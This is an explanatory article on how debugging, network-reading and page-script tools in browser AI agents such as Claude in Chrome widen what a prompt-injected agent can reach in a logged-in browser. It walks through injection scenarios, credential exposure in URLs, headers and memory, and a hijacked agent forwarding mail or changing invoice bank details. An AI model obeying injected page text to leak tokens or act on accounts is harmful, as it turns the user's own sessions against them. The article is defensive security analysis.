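# Excessive capability in AI agent tools: debugging and page-script access in a logged-in browser

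## What a browser agent is and what it inherits from a logged-in browser

A browser agent is an AI model that reads and operates web pages for a user. It does this by calling tools, which are functions run by the surrounding software. One tool might return the text of a page, while others click a button or type into a form. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas launched as whole browsers with a built-in agent. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is an extension that adds Claude models to an existing copy of Google Chrome.

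Much of a browser agent's appeal comes from its access to the user's logins. Plenty of workplace software has no connector for AI models; Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as examples. An agent in the browser can use this software because the user has already logged in, so the user doesn't have to share a password or set up an integration. But the agent can also get into everything else the browser is logged in to, whether or not the task requires it, and text on a web page can sometimes make an agent act against its user. How much harm follows depends a good deal on the agent's tools. Some agents have tools made for debugging websites, which expose more than a person sees on the page.

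### One request, step by step

When a user types "summarise my latest emails" into the agent's side panel, software combines that sentence with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of each available tool, then sends it all to the model. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. To read the emails, it outputs a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Other code carries out the request, and the result goes back into the conversation.

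The model's first request might be to open the mail site. The extension loads the site in a tab, and because the user logged in days ago, the inbox appears instead of a login form. The model's next request is for the contents of the page. According to Zenity's *Claude in Chrome*, a threat analysis by a company that sells security for AI agents, the extension can supply these as an outline of the page's buttons and text boxes, as raw text, or as a screenshot. The model now has a list of senders and subject lines. It requests a click on the first message, then the text of that message, and repeats this down the inbox until it writes a summary instead of another tool request.

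Even this small job can take a dozen turns of the loop. The user wrote one sentence of the resulting conversation, and nearly all the rest came from tool results, meaning from whoever wrote the emails. The model chooses each next step based on the whole conversation.

### Where an attacker's text comes in

Anyone who knows the user's email address can therefore add text to what the agent reads. Prompt injection is text in that content that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In Anthropic's example, which is close to the case above, a user asks for draft replies to emails, and a hidden instruction in one message makes the agent forward the other emails to the attacker. The text doesn't have to be visible to a person. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes tests with form fields hidden in a page's structure, and with text in web addresses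 and tab titles that only an agent might read.

A capable model can confuse a stranger's email with its user's request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why by comparing language models with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input, such as the name field of a form. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the input separately so that the database engine never reads the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, which includes both instructions and data. Developers can label tool results as untrusted and train a model to treat them accordingly, but the label is also part of the text from which the model predicts. The NCSC thinks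 it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

In the tests Anthropic reported at general release, with all safeguards running, attackers attempting injections succeeded against its newest models between 0% and 0.3% of the time. Anthropic still warns in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that the risk is not zero and that a successful attack could carry data out of the user's accounts. The capabilities an attacker would gain from a successful injection therefore still matter.

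### What a login consists of

Web servers handle each request separately and cannot by themselves connect it with earlier ones, so sites use cookies to link them. A cookie is a small piece of data that a site gives to the browser and that the browser sends back with later requests to the same site. When a user logs in, the site usually puts a session identifier in a cookie. This identifier is a long random value that the site has recorded against the user's account, and the site then accepts it in place of the password. The site will not normally ask again for the password, or for the code from the user's phone, until the session expires, the user logs out, or a sensitive operation triggers a fresh check.

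Many services also rely on access tokens, which are credentials, often issued under the OAuth standard, that let the holder call a service on a user's behalf. The scripts on a mail page, for example, might attach one to every request for new messages. The usual kind is a bearer token. The server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the requested operation, but it does not check who is presenting it, so an attacker can use a copy as well as the original. Some services tie tokens to a cryptographic key on the user's device, which makes a copy useless without that key, but a person approving an agent would need to check whether a given service does this.

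An attacker may gain two kinds of access. The first is a hijacked session, in which the attacker steers an agent inside the user's logged-in browser. The attacker never needs to see a cookie or token, because the browser attaches them to each request automatically, and can use the account for as long as the agent keeps following the wrong instructions. The second arises if the agent can also read a credential and send it elsewhere. The attacker may then continue using the account from another machine after the user has closed the browser. Ordinary clicking and reading tools mostly give the first kind of access, while debugging tools can make the second possible.

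### Why the browser's own protections do not settle it

A browser's main defence against hostile pages is the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port, so https://mail.example.com and https://bank.example.com are separate origins although they share a parent domain. A script on a page from one origin generally cannot read another origin's data unless the other site allows it, so a malicious page in one tab cannot simply read the inbox open in the next.

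An agent can carry text across that boundary without breaking the rule. When it reads a page in one tab, the text goes into the model's conversation. It may then type some of that text into a second tab. The policy doesn't block either action because each is legitimate within its own origin, and a person could do the same by reading and retyping. According to Zenity, browser security developed on the assumption that a human user is the trusted party who connects one site with another. The agent takes over that role, and text written by a stranger can influence it.

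Websites are in no better position to intervene. The agent's requests come from the user's own browser, with the user's cookies and network address. Zenity calls the agent's actions indistinguishable from those of the logged-in user, which may be slightly overstated, since a site could look for telltale timing or patterns of movement. But no such signal is dependable, so a mail server that receives an instruction to forward forty messages can be expected to treat it as the account holder's. Anthropic's safety guidance also makes users responsible for whatever Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including sending messages and making purchases.

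### Excessive agency

OWASP, an open community best known for its ranked lists of software risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for the condition in which a fooled model can do serious damage. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions to follow from a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, regardless of what made the model malfunction. The last clause is useful because it puts the fault in what the surrounding system allowed, whether the cause was an attacker, a badly worded request or a plain mistake.

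OWASP traces the condition to three root causes, which can occur together:

- *Excessive functionality* means that the agent has tools, or functions within tools, that the job does not need. An agent that only summarises email but can also run JavaScript in the page has this problem.
- *Excessive permissions* means that the agent's access to other systems is wider than the job needs. The same email agent would have it if it worked in the user's everyday browser, where the payroll system and the company's cloud console were also logged in.
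- *Excessive autonomy* means that high-impact actions go ahead without independent verification and approval. A browser agent that presses "send" or "delete" with nobody confirming the action is an example.

In one OWASP scenario, a mailbox assistant has a plug-in that can send messages as well as read them, and a malicious email induces the assistant to search the inbox and forward what it finds. OWASP proposes three remedies: a plug-in that can only read, an OAuth login limited to read-only access, and a rule that the user must press "send" personally. The read-only login does not carry over well to a browser agent, because the cookie from an ordinary website login usually allows everything the user may do on that site, and few sites offer a read-only version. An agent working through the web page can therefore usually send and delete messages, and the user has to limit it some other way.

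Excessive agency rose from sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of security risks for LLM applications to third in the 2026 edition. OWASP's announcement (2026) gives the new rank only in a supporter's statement by Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of Zenity, but SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* also lists it third, after prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information. Bargury says expert opinion and the record of real incidents agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but OWASP did check its community's ranking against thousands of incidents for this edition. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, similarly advises assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and putting enforceable controls around what it can access and do.

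### Reach

Before approving a browser agent's set-up, it helps to inspect the agent's reach, which is everything a hijacked session can read, change or send. Reach depends on the agent's tools, the logins present in its browser, and the sites on which it may act. These factors can't be measured exactly, but they multiply in a loose sense, because each added login gives every existing tool another account to work on, and each added tool applies to every account already there. Sharply restricting any of the three therefore reduces the agent's overall reach.

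The email request shows the effect. In each set-up below, the user types the same sentence and gets the same kind of help when nothing goes wrong.

| Tools | Logins in the browser | Permitted sites | What a hijacked session could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, click, type | Mail only | Mail site only | All mail, including the power to send and delete it |
| Read, click, type, plus debugging and page-script tools | Mail only | Mail site only | The same, plus data and possibly credentials that the page handles out of sight |
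| Read, click, type | Everything the user uses | Any site | Mail, files, workplace systems and accounts, with the whole web as a place to send what it finds |
| Read, click, type | None | Any site | Public pages, and whatever the user has put into the conversation |

The first row is less safe than it looks. Confining the agent to the mail site does not stop it from leaking the mail, because the site is designed for sending messages to outsiders. The last row is the safest, but the agent there cannot do the job unless the user pastes the emails in. Applying least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the authority its task needs, involves roughly this trade-off.

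Logins are the factor users are most likely to overlook, because the agent gets them without anyone choosing to share them. Zenity complains that Claude in Chrome is always logged in and that no setting changes this. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, confirms that Claude shares the browser's login state when linked to it and can access any site where the user is already signed in. The agent inherits every login by default when it works in the user's everyday browser, but users can avoid this. They can run the extension in a separate browser profile that has no sensitive accounts, as Anthropic recommends, or use the browser inside Anthropic's desktop app, which is separate from the user's own tabs and logins, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*.

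### How debugging tools came to be there

Anthropic gave its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, debugging tools to meet a sensible request from developers. Tasks such as summarising an inbox don't require a list of network requests. On 18 December 2025 Anthropic linked Claude in Chrome to Claude Code, which writes and edits software from a developer's terminal, and described the link as its "most requested feature". According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), Claude could now read console errors, network requests and the state of the DOM (the browser's live model of the page's structure) to help debug problems.

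Linking Claude Code to the browser helps web developers debug. Suppose Claude Code has built a sign-up form, the button does nothing, and no error appears on the page. The console, where the browser and the page's scripts record errors, may show that a script failed, and the list of network requests may show that the form sent its data to an address that does not exist. Before the link, the developer had to find these messages and copy them into the terminal by hand. Now the agent can open the page, read the errors and correct the code, in what Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* calls a build-test-verify workflow.

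The extension needs Chrome's "debugger" permission just to click, type and take screenshots. That permission gives an extension access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface that debugging and automation software uses to inspect and control Chrome. The same interface can report network traffic and run scripts in a page, so much of what the extension needed to do those things was probably already in place.

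The December release also opened the extension to every paid plan, so the tools reached many people who have presumably never debugged a website. Zenity extracted the tool list from the extension's system prompt and found a network request reader, a console reader and a tool that lets the agent run JavaScript of its choosing in the open page. These tools carry modest risk for a developer testing a half-built form, because the developer wrote most of the page and often uses a dummy account. The agent may have the same three tools in a working inbox, where strangers write the content and the account is real.

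## Checking what network and console readers expose

Claude in Chrome's network request reader returns less than Chrome's own network panel shows. According to Zenity, it lists every HTTP request from a tab but leaves out headers and message bodies. Zenity also warns that the list can give the model OAuth tokens and session identifiers. This can happen even without headers and bodies because websites sometimes put credentials in a request's URL, which every network reader returns.

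A request consists of an address, headers and sometimes a body. The address identifies the server and the resource. It may include a query string, the part after a question mark where sites put extra values such as a search term. Headers contain information about the request, including the user's cookies. The body contains what the browser is sending, such as a completed form. The response has a status code, headers and usually a body. Credentials can appear in any of these parts, so anyone approving an agent needs to find out which parts its network reader returns.

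### Three depths of network reader

Network readers work at three depths:

- *Addresses only.* The tool lists each request's method (usually GET to fetch something or POST to send something), its address and the response status.
- *Addresses with headers.* The tool adds headers, where most cookies and many access tokens travel.
- *Full requests and responses.* The tool adds the bodies, so the agent can read nearly everything that passed between the page and the server.

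Claude in Chrome's network reader belongs at the shallowest depth. The pseudonymous developer sshh12 (2026) read the extension's source code and listed the tool's inputs in *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)*: a tab, an address filter, a maximum number of requests and an option to clear the list. None of them lets the agent request headers or bodies, which fits Zenity's account.

Chrome DevTools for agents, Google's package for letting a coding agent control and inspect a live Chrome browser, reaches the third depth. It normally starts a separate copy of Chrome, but an operator can connect it to a browser where the user is already logged in. Google's *Chrome DevTools for agents* lists two network tools, and the package's test code (Google, 2025) shows what they return. One lists the method, address and status of each request. The other shows a single request from that list with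 its request and response headers and bodies, along with any redirects. It shortens long bodies before the model sees them, but it can also save them in full to a file. Both tools are on by default.

Playwright MCP, which connects Microsoft's browser automation software to AI models, has the same arrangement. Playwright's *Network & Mocking* describes one tool that returns a numbered list of requests and another that returns the headers and bodies of any request on it. Both are in the core set, so the agent always has them. Cloudflare's version is closer to the middle depth. Glama's *browser_network_requests*, a directory entry for that version, shows a single tool with options to include request headers and bodies. The model sets those options, so an attacker steering the agent could turn them on. A reviewer should therefore rate a tool set by the deepest result the agent can request, even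 if the first call returns only addresses.

That rating can change with an update. Release notes in NewReleases' *npm @playwright/mcp 0.0.69* record that Playwright's list tool gained optional headers and bodies. According to NewReleases' *npm @playwright/mcp 0.0.72*, the new second tool later provided those details instead, though the list tool kept its name. Google's and Playwright's sample configurations both install the latest version, so an operator who copies them could approve a tool and later run a version that exposes a different level of detail.

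Readers also differ in how far back they go. Playwright's list starts when the current page loaded. Chrome DevTools for agents can return requests and console messages from before the agent moved to a new page, according to Google's *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 145)*. The agent may therefore still be able to read requests from a login while working on something else.

### How secrets get into addresses

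Logging in through another service usually puts a secret in a URL. When a user chooses to sign in with a work account, the login service sends the browser back to the original site with a login code in the query string, and the site exchanges that code for an access token. The core OAuth 2.0 standard of 2012 recommends that codes expire within ten minutes and forbids using one twice. The site normally exchanges the code almost immediately, so it has typically stopped working by the time a network reader shows it. A code from a login that failed halfway may still work, although many services also tie it to the software that started the login.

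An access token in a query string is more serious, because its holder can use it repeatedly. The OAuth standard for bearer tokens, also from 2012, described this method but advised against it, partly because web servers tend to log addresses. The *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (2025) forbids clients from passing access tokens this way. Not every site complies. The browser's standard features for receiving live updates don't let a page's script add an Authorization header, so some developers put a token in the address instead.

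Password-reset links and signed download links are designed to work for anyone who has the URL. A reset link contains a long random code, and the first person to open it can usually choose a new password. An agent that reads email can get a reset link from the message without any network tool. A signed download link contains an expiry time and a signature from the storage service. Until it expires, anyone who has it can download the file without logging in.

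Some addresses also have a fragment, the part after "#". Browsers don't send fragments to the server, but scripts on the page can read them, and an older form of OAuth login returned the access token there. The 2025 guidance advises against that form too. The Chrome DevTools Protocol reports the fragment separately from the rest of the address, so whether a network reader records it depends on how the reader was written. The sample addresses in Playwright's documentation and Google's test code contain no fragments, and the description of Claude in Chrome's reader doesn't mention them. A reviewer can check any of these tools by opening a page whose address ends in a made-up fragment and then asking the agent for the list.

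Even if that list omits the fragment, the agent may still see it. Claude in Chrome's text-extraction tool also returns the page's full address, including the fragment, according to sshh12. Another tool returns the addresses of all tabs in the agent's group. Removing the network reader would therefore not hide the address of an open page, though many sites shorten the exposure by removing a code or token from the address bar soon after login.

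### Headers and bodies

Headers hold the credentials that keep a user logged in. The browser sends session identifiers in the Cookie header, and the server creates or replaces them with Set-Cookie. Scripts usually send access tokens in the Authorization header. A network reader that returns these headers can reveal even cookies that the site has made unreadable to scripts. Playwright's programming library has one method that omits cookie headers and another that includes them, so a reviewer should test the finished tool with a dummy cookie to see whether it returns cookie headers.

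Some headers repeat addresses. When a server redirects the browser, the Location header contains the next address, including any login code in it. The Referer header contains the address of the page a request came from, normally including its query string if the request stays within one site.

Request and response bodies are the least predictable part of what a network reader exposes. A login form sends the password in a request body, and a token service returns new tokens in a response body. Most other body content is the user's own data, including fields that the server sends but the page never displays.

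### A page load with dummy values

Suppose a user asks an agent to check an invoice. The agent opens an invented accounting site, which logs the user in through the company's single sign-on service, where one login covers many applications. The browser makes eight requests:

1. `GET login.example.com/authorize` carries the single sign-on cookie. The response redirects the browser to the next address.
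2. `GET app.example.com/callback?code=DUMMY-CODE` delivers the login code. The response sets a session cookie.
3. `GET app.example.com/invoices` carries the session cookie and loads the page.
4. `GET static.example.com/app.js` loads the page's script and contains no secret.
5. `POST app.example.com/token` returns an access token and a refresh token in the response body. The holder of a refresh token can exchange it for new access tokens.
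6. `GET api.example.com/invoices?year=2026` carries the access token in its Authorization header and returns the invoice data.
7. `GET live.example.com/events?access_token=DUMMY-EVENTS` opens a stream of live updates, using a separate token.
8. `GET files.example.com/0042.pdf?signature=DUMMY-SIGNATURE` fetches an invoice through a signed link.

The lifetimes in the table are invented too. Each service sets its own, and an operator would have to look them up.

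| Secret | Addresses only | With headers | Full | Can someone replay a copy, and for how long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Normally no, because the site has already spent it |
| Live-update token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for 1 hour, to receive updates |
| Signature on the PDF link | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for 15 minutes, for that file only |
| Single sign-on cookie | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for 7 days, possibly to enter other applications |
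| Session cookie | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for 12 hours or until logout |
| Access token | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for 1 hour |
| Refresh token | No | No | Yes | Yes, for 30 days, unless the service replaces or revokes it |
| Invoice data | No | No | Yes | Not a credential, but a copy never expires |

On this site, a reader that returns only addresses exposes three credentials, one already useless and the other two narrow in scope. Adding headers increases the exposure most, because they include the cookies for the accounting site and perhaps for everything else behind the single sign-on. Adding bodies exposes the longest-lived credential. If a badly built site put the session identifier in its addresses, the addresses alone would be enough to take over the session.

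### The Okta breach

People recorded browser traffic in full before they had agents to do it. An HTTP Archive (HAR) file is a browser's saved record of its requests and responses. Okta, whose software manages logins for other organisations, routinely asks customers for HAR files so its support staff can reproduce a fault. In its first advisory on the 2023 breach, Okta (2023) acknowledged that these files can contain cookies and session tokens that let an attacker impersonate a user.

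An intruder had access to Okta's support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023 and reached files belonging to 134 customers. The intruder used session tokens from HAR files to hijack the Okta sessions of five of those customers, according to the company's account of the causes, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023).

One of the five was the security company BeyondTrust. On 2 October, one of its administrators uploaded a HAR file at the request of Okta's support staff. Within 30 minutes, an attacker was using the session cookie from the file (BeyondTrust, 2023). The administrator's account was protected by FIDO2 authentication, a login method that resists phishing, but this didn't stop the attacker because the cookie belonged to a session that was already logged in. BeyondTrust allowed access to the administration console only from devices it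 managed, which blocked the attacker there. The attacker then used the same cookie with Okta's API, where that rule did not apply, and created a backdoor account. BeyondTrust's monitoring detected this, and its staff disabled the account before anyone used it.

The password-management company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, and BeyondTrust did so on 2 October, but Okta did not begin revoking the tokens in the stolen files until 17 October. Okta missed the downloads for 14 days because its investigators had searched the logs for people opening support cases. The intruder had instead gone directly to a list of files, which produced a different type of log entry.

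The breach involved no prompt injection, but it is good evidence of how useful a stolen recording is to an attacker. The administrator had to export the file and upload it deliberately, whereas an agent with a full-depth reader can obtain similar data with a couple of tool calls during an unrelated task.

Okta now tries to remove secrets from HAR files on upload. Cloudflare, another of the five customers, built a tool for cleaning them. *Introducing HAR Sanitizer* (Johnson, 2023) presents the tool as a response to the attack. In March 2026, Cloudflare added a filter that can block uploads of HAR files that have not gone through this tool (Cloudflare, 2026). These measures look for HAR files, so they would probably miss the same cookie in an agent's tool result, which is ordinary text in a conversation.

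### Header redaction and its gaps

Header redaction replaces the values of sensitive headers before a tool returns its result. Ordinary code does this, so a hijacked model cannot skip it. Chrome DevTools for agents offers redaction through the `--redactNetworkHeaders` setting, which is off by default.

Chrome's own developer tools leave cookies out of exported recordings by default, whereas someone configuring an agent must take an extra step to remove them. Chromium's *[network] Export sanitized HARs by default* omits the Cookie, Set-Cookie and Authorization headers from a HAR export unless the user first enables a setting for sensitive data. Debugging a login can require the real headers, but few other tasks do.

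Turning the setting on leaves much of the example exposed. It should hide the two cookies and the copy of the access token in the Authorization header. The live-update token and the PDF signature remain visible in the addresses, and the access and refresh tokens remain visible in the body of the fifth request. Google's documentation says only that the setting covers "some of the network headers considered sensitive", so an operator whose services use custom headers for their keys needs to test whether it hides them.

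A more thorough open-source redactor, docs.rs' *redact.rs*, lists seven sensitive headers and eleven query-string keys, such as `access_token` and `signature`. It also lists Location, Referer and Content-Location as headers that hold addresses. Redaction by name misses any name that isn't on the list. The eleven keys do not include `code`, the usual name for a login code, though a separate check for opaque-looking values might catch it.

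### Console messages and memory snapshots

A console reader exposes whatever the site's developers have logged, and Zenity points out that developers have generally thought of the console as visible only to themselves. They may have left in a line that prints every response from the token service. The console also shows the browser's own error messages, which often include the address of a failed request. If the live-update request in the example failed, the token in its address could appear in the console, even for an agent with no network reader.

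Claude in Chrome's console reader returns only messages from the current domain, up to 100 unless the model asks for more. These limits reduce the volume but do not filter out secrets. Playwright MCP version 0.0.77 added a filter that, according to Bug0's *Playwright MCP and CLI now redact secrets from console logs*, removes console text matching secrets the operator has already loaded into the tool. The filter can catch a test account's password if the operator has loaded it, but it would normally miss the session token, which the site creates at login. Scripts on a hostile page can also write to the console, so an attacker can inject text through the reader as well.

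Memory tools can expose more than network and console readers do. A heap snapshot is a copy of the objects that a page's scripts hold in memory, including text the page has received but not displayed. In June, Google's *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 150)* (2026) announced tools for capturing and analysing these snapshots in Chrome DevTools for agents. In July, Google's *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 151)* (2026) described a tool that finds duplicate strings. The August release, covered in Google's *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 152)* (2026), lets an agent inspect the detailed properties of individual objects. These tools are meant for finding memory leaks, but they may also expose access tokens, because a token is a string and the page's script has to keep it somewhere in order to use it.

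For the same page load, the two kinds of tool could reveal the following:

| Secret | Console reader | Memory snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Login code | If a script or an error message prints the address | If a script still holds the address |
| Live-update token and PDF signature | If a script or an error message prints the address | Likely, if a script built or received the address |
| Single sign-on and session cookies | Only if a script can read and print them | Normally absent if scripts cannot read them |
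| Access and refresh tokens | If a script prints them | Likely while the page is using them |
| Invoice data | If a script prints it | Likely while the page is using it |

A copied credential stays valid for the same length of time whichever tool exposed it, so the replay times for the network readers also apply here. Header redaction has no effect on either tool. Google's configuration guide lists two settings for the memory tools: a category that is on by default and a memory-debugging option that is off. It does not explain how the two interact, so a reviewer should check the list of tools the agent actually receives.

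### In the model's context, or out of the browser

When a reader returns a token, the token enters the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. If the model runs on a provider's servers, they have already received a copy. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* says that the company's package runs locally and does not send session tokens to Google, but warns that the connected agent has access to all data in the browser profile, including cookies. The assurance covers only Google's package, so the agent may still pass what it reads to a model hosted by another company.

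A token in the agent's context is exposed, since it may remain in the provider's records or a saved transcript. For an attacker to get it, the agent has to send it somewhere the attacker can read. The agent could do this with ordinary tools, by typing the token into a form, including it in a message or opening a URL that contains it. An agent that can read tokens but can't send anything to outsiders is safer, but few browser agents are restricted this way.

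Data can also leak without an attacker. By default, the performance tools in Chrome DevTools for agents send URLs from their recordings to a Google service that returns speed measurements from real users. If a URL's path contains a reset code, the code could be sent too. An operator can turn this off separately from the network tools. Google's and Playwright's readers can also save request details to disk. A token in a saved file may never enter the model's context, but the file can remain after the session ends, and another tool may be able to upload it.

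Debugging a trusted site before opening a hostile page offers little protection, because any token the agent reads stays in the conversation unless the software removes it. Even an hour later, an attacker can use text on the hostile page to ask for the token, and the agent can supply it without using the network reader again.

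## Checking what a page-script tool can do

JavaScript that an agent runs through a page-script tool can do much the same things as the site's own code. According to sshh12, scripts run this way in Claude in Chrome version 1.0.56 can work with the page's structure and variables, and the tool automatically returns the result of the last expression to the model.

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products, including Atlas, Comet and Chrome with Gemini, for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). Only Claude in Chrome would run JavaScript that was not already in the page. They describe this as the most dangerous capability an agent might have. Their tests recorded what each agent did when asked, so another product may have had the ability and declined to use it. Google's DevTools package for coding agents, which they did not test, also includes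 a script tool.

### From reading the page to changing the account

Suppose the agent is working on the invented accounting site from the earlier example, with the user logged in at `app.example.com`. A script in that page could do the following:

1. It reads the page, including hidden form fields and data that the page has loaded but not displayed.
2. It reads the site's local storage, which the browser keeps separately for each origin and preserves after the tab closes. Some sites keep access tokens there.
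3. It requests other pages from the same site, such as last year's invoices. The browser attaches the session cookie to each request, and the script can read the replies because they come from its own origin.
4. It changes something, such as the bank details that appear on new invoices.
5. It returns what it found to the model.

The fourth step usually requires an anti-forgery token. Because browsers attach cookies automatically, a hostile site can try to make a visitor's browser send a request to the accounting site, an attack called cross-site request forgery. The accounting site can defend against this by putting an unpredictable value, the token, in its pages and rejecting any change that arrives without it. The same-origin policy stops the hostile site from reading the token, but a script inside the accounting page can read it and include it in a request. *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based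 Applications*, an Internet Engineering Task Force best-practice document by Parecki, De Ryck and Waite, describes a version that keeps the token in a cookie. The site's own code has to read this cookie and copy its value into a header, so any other script in the page can do the same.

The server can't distinguish a malicious script's requests from those of the legitimate application, according to Parecki and colleagues. They say it is commonly accepted that application-level security measures cannot prevent such requests. A site can still ask for the password or a code from the user's phone before a sensitive change. The script has neither, so this check should stop it unless the user is persuaded to help.

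The same-origin policy still applies. A script at `app.example.com` can't read the user's bank page or the single sign-on service's cookies. But it may be able to call the invoice service at `api.example.com`, because that service has to accept requests from the accounting site's pages for the site to work.

### What HttpOnly prevents

HttpOnly is a flag that a site can set on a cookie to stop scripts from reading it. The browser continues to attach the cookie to requests, including requests that a script sends. Flavio Copes' *Browser security boundaries*, a lesson for web developers, puts it this way: "Reading and sending are separate concerns." For a session cookie, the flag has these effects:

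| Can a script in the page do this? | Ordinary cookie | HttpOnly cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Read the session identifier | Yes | No |
| Send the site requests that carry it | Yes | Yes |
| Read the site's replies to those requests | Yes | Yes |
| Pass on a copy for use from another machine | Yes, until the session ends | No |

HttpOnly therefore confines the attacker to the user's browser. Parecki and colleagues rank control of the application inside the browser as less serious than a stolen access token, and a stolen refresh token as the most serious outcome. An attacker with a token can send any request to any server that accepts the token, while one working through the page has to stay within the rules that apply to that page. For example, an administration server can refuse requests from pages on the company's public site even if the requests carry a valid token.

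The flag protects only the cookies that the site sets it on. Local storage has no equivalent, so a script can copy any token it finds there. In applications that handle the whole OAuth login in the browser, a script may also be able to obtain new tokens while the user remains logged in to the login service. Parecki and colleagues know of no practical defence against this for applications built that way, and short token lifetimes don't help because the new tokens are the attacker's own. For business applications, they strongly recommend keeping the tokens on the site's server and only a session cookie in the browser. A script can still act through the page under this design, but it can't take a token. Someone approving an agent for a service can ask the supplier which design the service uses.

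Even with that design, a short period of control can have lasting effects. If the site lets a logged-in user add a recovery address or create an API key without confirming their identity again, an attacker can take over the account without reading a cookie.

### How well "XSS as-a-service" fits

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw in a website that lets an attacker's script run in its pages. For example, a forum has this flaw if someone can post a comment containing code that other visitors' browsers run as part of the forum. The script can then do everything described above on the forum, acting as whichever visitor is logged in. Zenity notes that much effort has gone into preventing XSS since browsers first appeared, and calls Claude in Chrome's script tool "XSS as-a-service".

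The comparison with XSS is accurate for any single page, because a hijacked agent's script has access to the same data, anti-forgery tokens and cookies the browser sends automatically. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) supports the wider analogy. Trail of Bits, a security company, attacked several agentic browsers, and some of the attacks leaked data between sites. It found the attacks functionally similar to XSS and cross-site request forgery, and blames inadequate isolation.

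The agent's version is worse than XSS in one respect, because it doesn't require a flaw that the website's developers could fix. Sites prevent XSS by making submitted text harmless before displaying it, and many also set a Content Security Policy, which tells the browser which scripts it may run in a page. These measures don't stop a script that arrives through the browser's debugging interface. *When your user is an AI agent*, a personal post by someone who works on Google's package, confirms that such scripts run regardless of the policy.

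A hijacked agent can also move between sites. An XSS flaw in a forum gives an attacker access to that forum, whereas an agent can run one script in the user's mail, then open the accounting site and run another there. It can carry results between the sites in its conversation. The attacker also doesn't need to study each site beforehand, because the model can read the page and write a script for it.

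An agent can sometimes act on another site without leaving the page. Many pages contain iframes, which display content from another site, and the same-origin policy separates them from the surrounding page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude in Chrome would run scripts inside these frames as well as in the main page. They used this to demonstrate a forged action on another site, but they gave the agent the instructions themselves because they had no working prompt injection.

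Given that caveat, the "as-a-service" in Zenity's phrase, which suggests something available on demand, overstates how easily an attacker can get a script to run. An XSS script runs automatically for every visitor who opens the affected page, whereas a prompt injection affects only visitors who are using an agent, and only if the model follows the injected instructions. Claude in Chrome refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple test instructions, and attackers rarely succeeded in the Anthropic tests mentioned earlier. The extension also blocks some categories of site completely.

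A hijacked agent may be closer to a developer who has been talked into pasting a stranger's code into the browser's console. Chromium's *Chrome DevTools Frontend Security Policy & Threat Model* classes that trick as social engineering and excludes it from the threats the developer tools must resist, because the tools are meant to run code. The policy is stricter about the AI features in Chrome's developer tools. It normally treats prompt injection there as a functional bug, but counts it as a vulnerability if it crosses between origins or runs unauthorised debugging commands.

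### A ladder of power

Page script is the middle of three levels of control. It gives an agent more control than the ordinary tools for reading, clicking and typing, but less than full access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol.

| Level | What it adds | How fast it works | What a watching user would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking and typing | Anything a user could do through the page | Usually one action per model request | Pages opening, forms filling, messages leaving |
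| Page script | Undisplayed data, local storage and direct requests to the site | Many actions in one tool call | Possibly nothing on the page |
| Full DevTools Protocol | Every cookie, every open tab and the traffic between browser and sites | Many commands in quick succession, across all tabs | A connection prompt and a banner in some set-ups, or no window at all |

The version of Claude in Chrome that sshh12 examined clicks by moving the pointer, waiting a tenth of a second, then pressing and releasing the button. It types one character at a time. Most of the delay comes from the model, which has to choose each action and often needs a new screenshot first. Forwarding forty emails this way could take more than a hundred requests, with message windows opening and closing throughout, so an attentive user would have time to stop it.

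Ordinary tools can still expose more than the user sees. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Claude in Chrome and Atlas's agent mode both read text that a password field displayed as dots. According to Claude's output, the text came from its page-reading tool, so removing the script tool might not prevent this.

A single page script can send forty requests in a loop, and it may finish before the user notices it has started. It can send them directly to the site's server without opening a message window. The agent's side panel may show that a script ran, but the page itself might not change.

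A tool with **full protocol access** can copy cookies even if they are marked HttpOnly. Chrome DevTools' official reference, *Network Domain*, lists a command that returns all the browser's cookies, though an equivalent elsewhere in the protocol has now replaced it. *When your user is an AI agent* confirms that the results include HttpOnly cookies. The same connection can attach to any open tab and run scripts there. An attacker with this access could copy the sessions of many sites at once, including sites the agent never visited during the task.

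What the user sees depends on how the software connects. When Google's package uses its auto-connect option to connect to a running browser, Chrome asks the user to allow each connection and displays a banner saying that automated test software is controlling the browser. Neither shows what the software is doing, so the banner looks the same whether the agent is measuring a slow page or copying cookies. The agent can copy the user's cookies and work in another tab, which a colleague watching a shared screen can't do, so the post's comparison to screen sharing understates the agent's access. In headless mode, which Google's *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents* suggests for background tasks, Chrome has no visible window.

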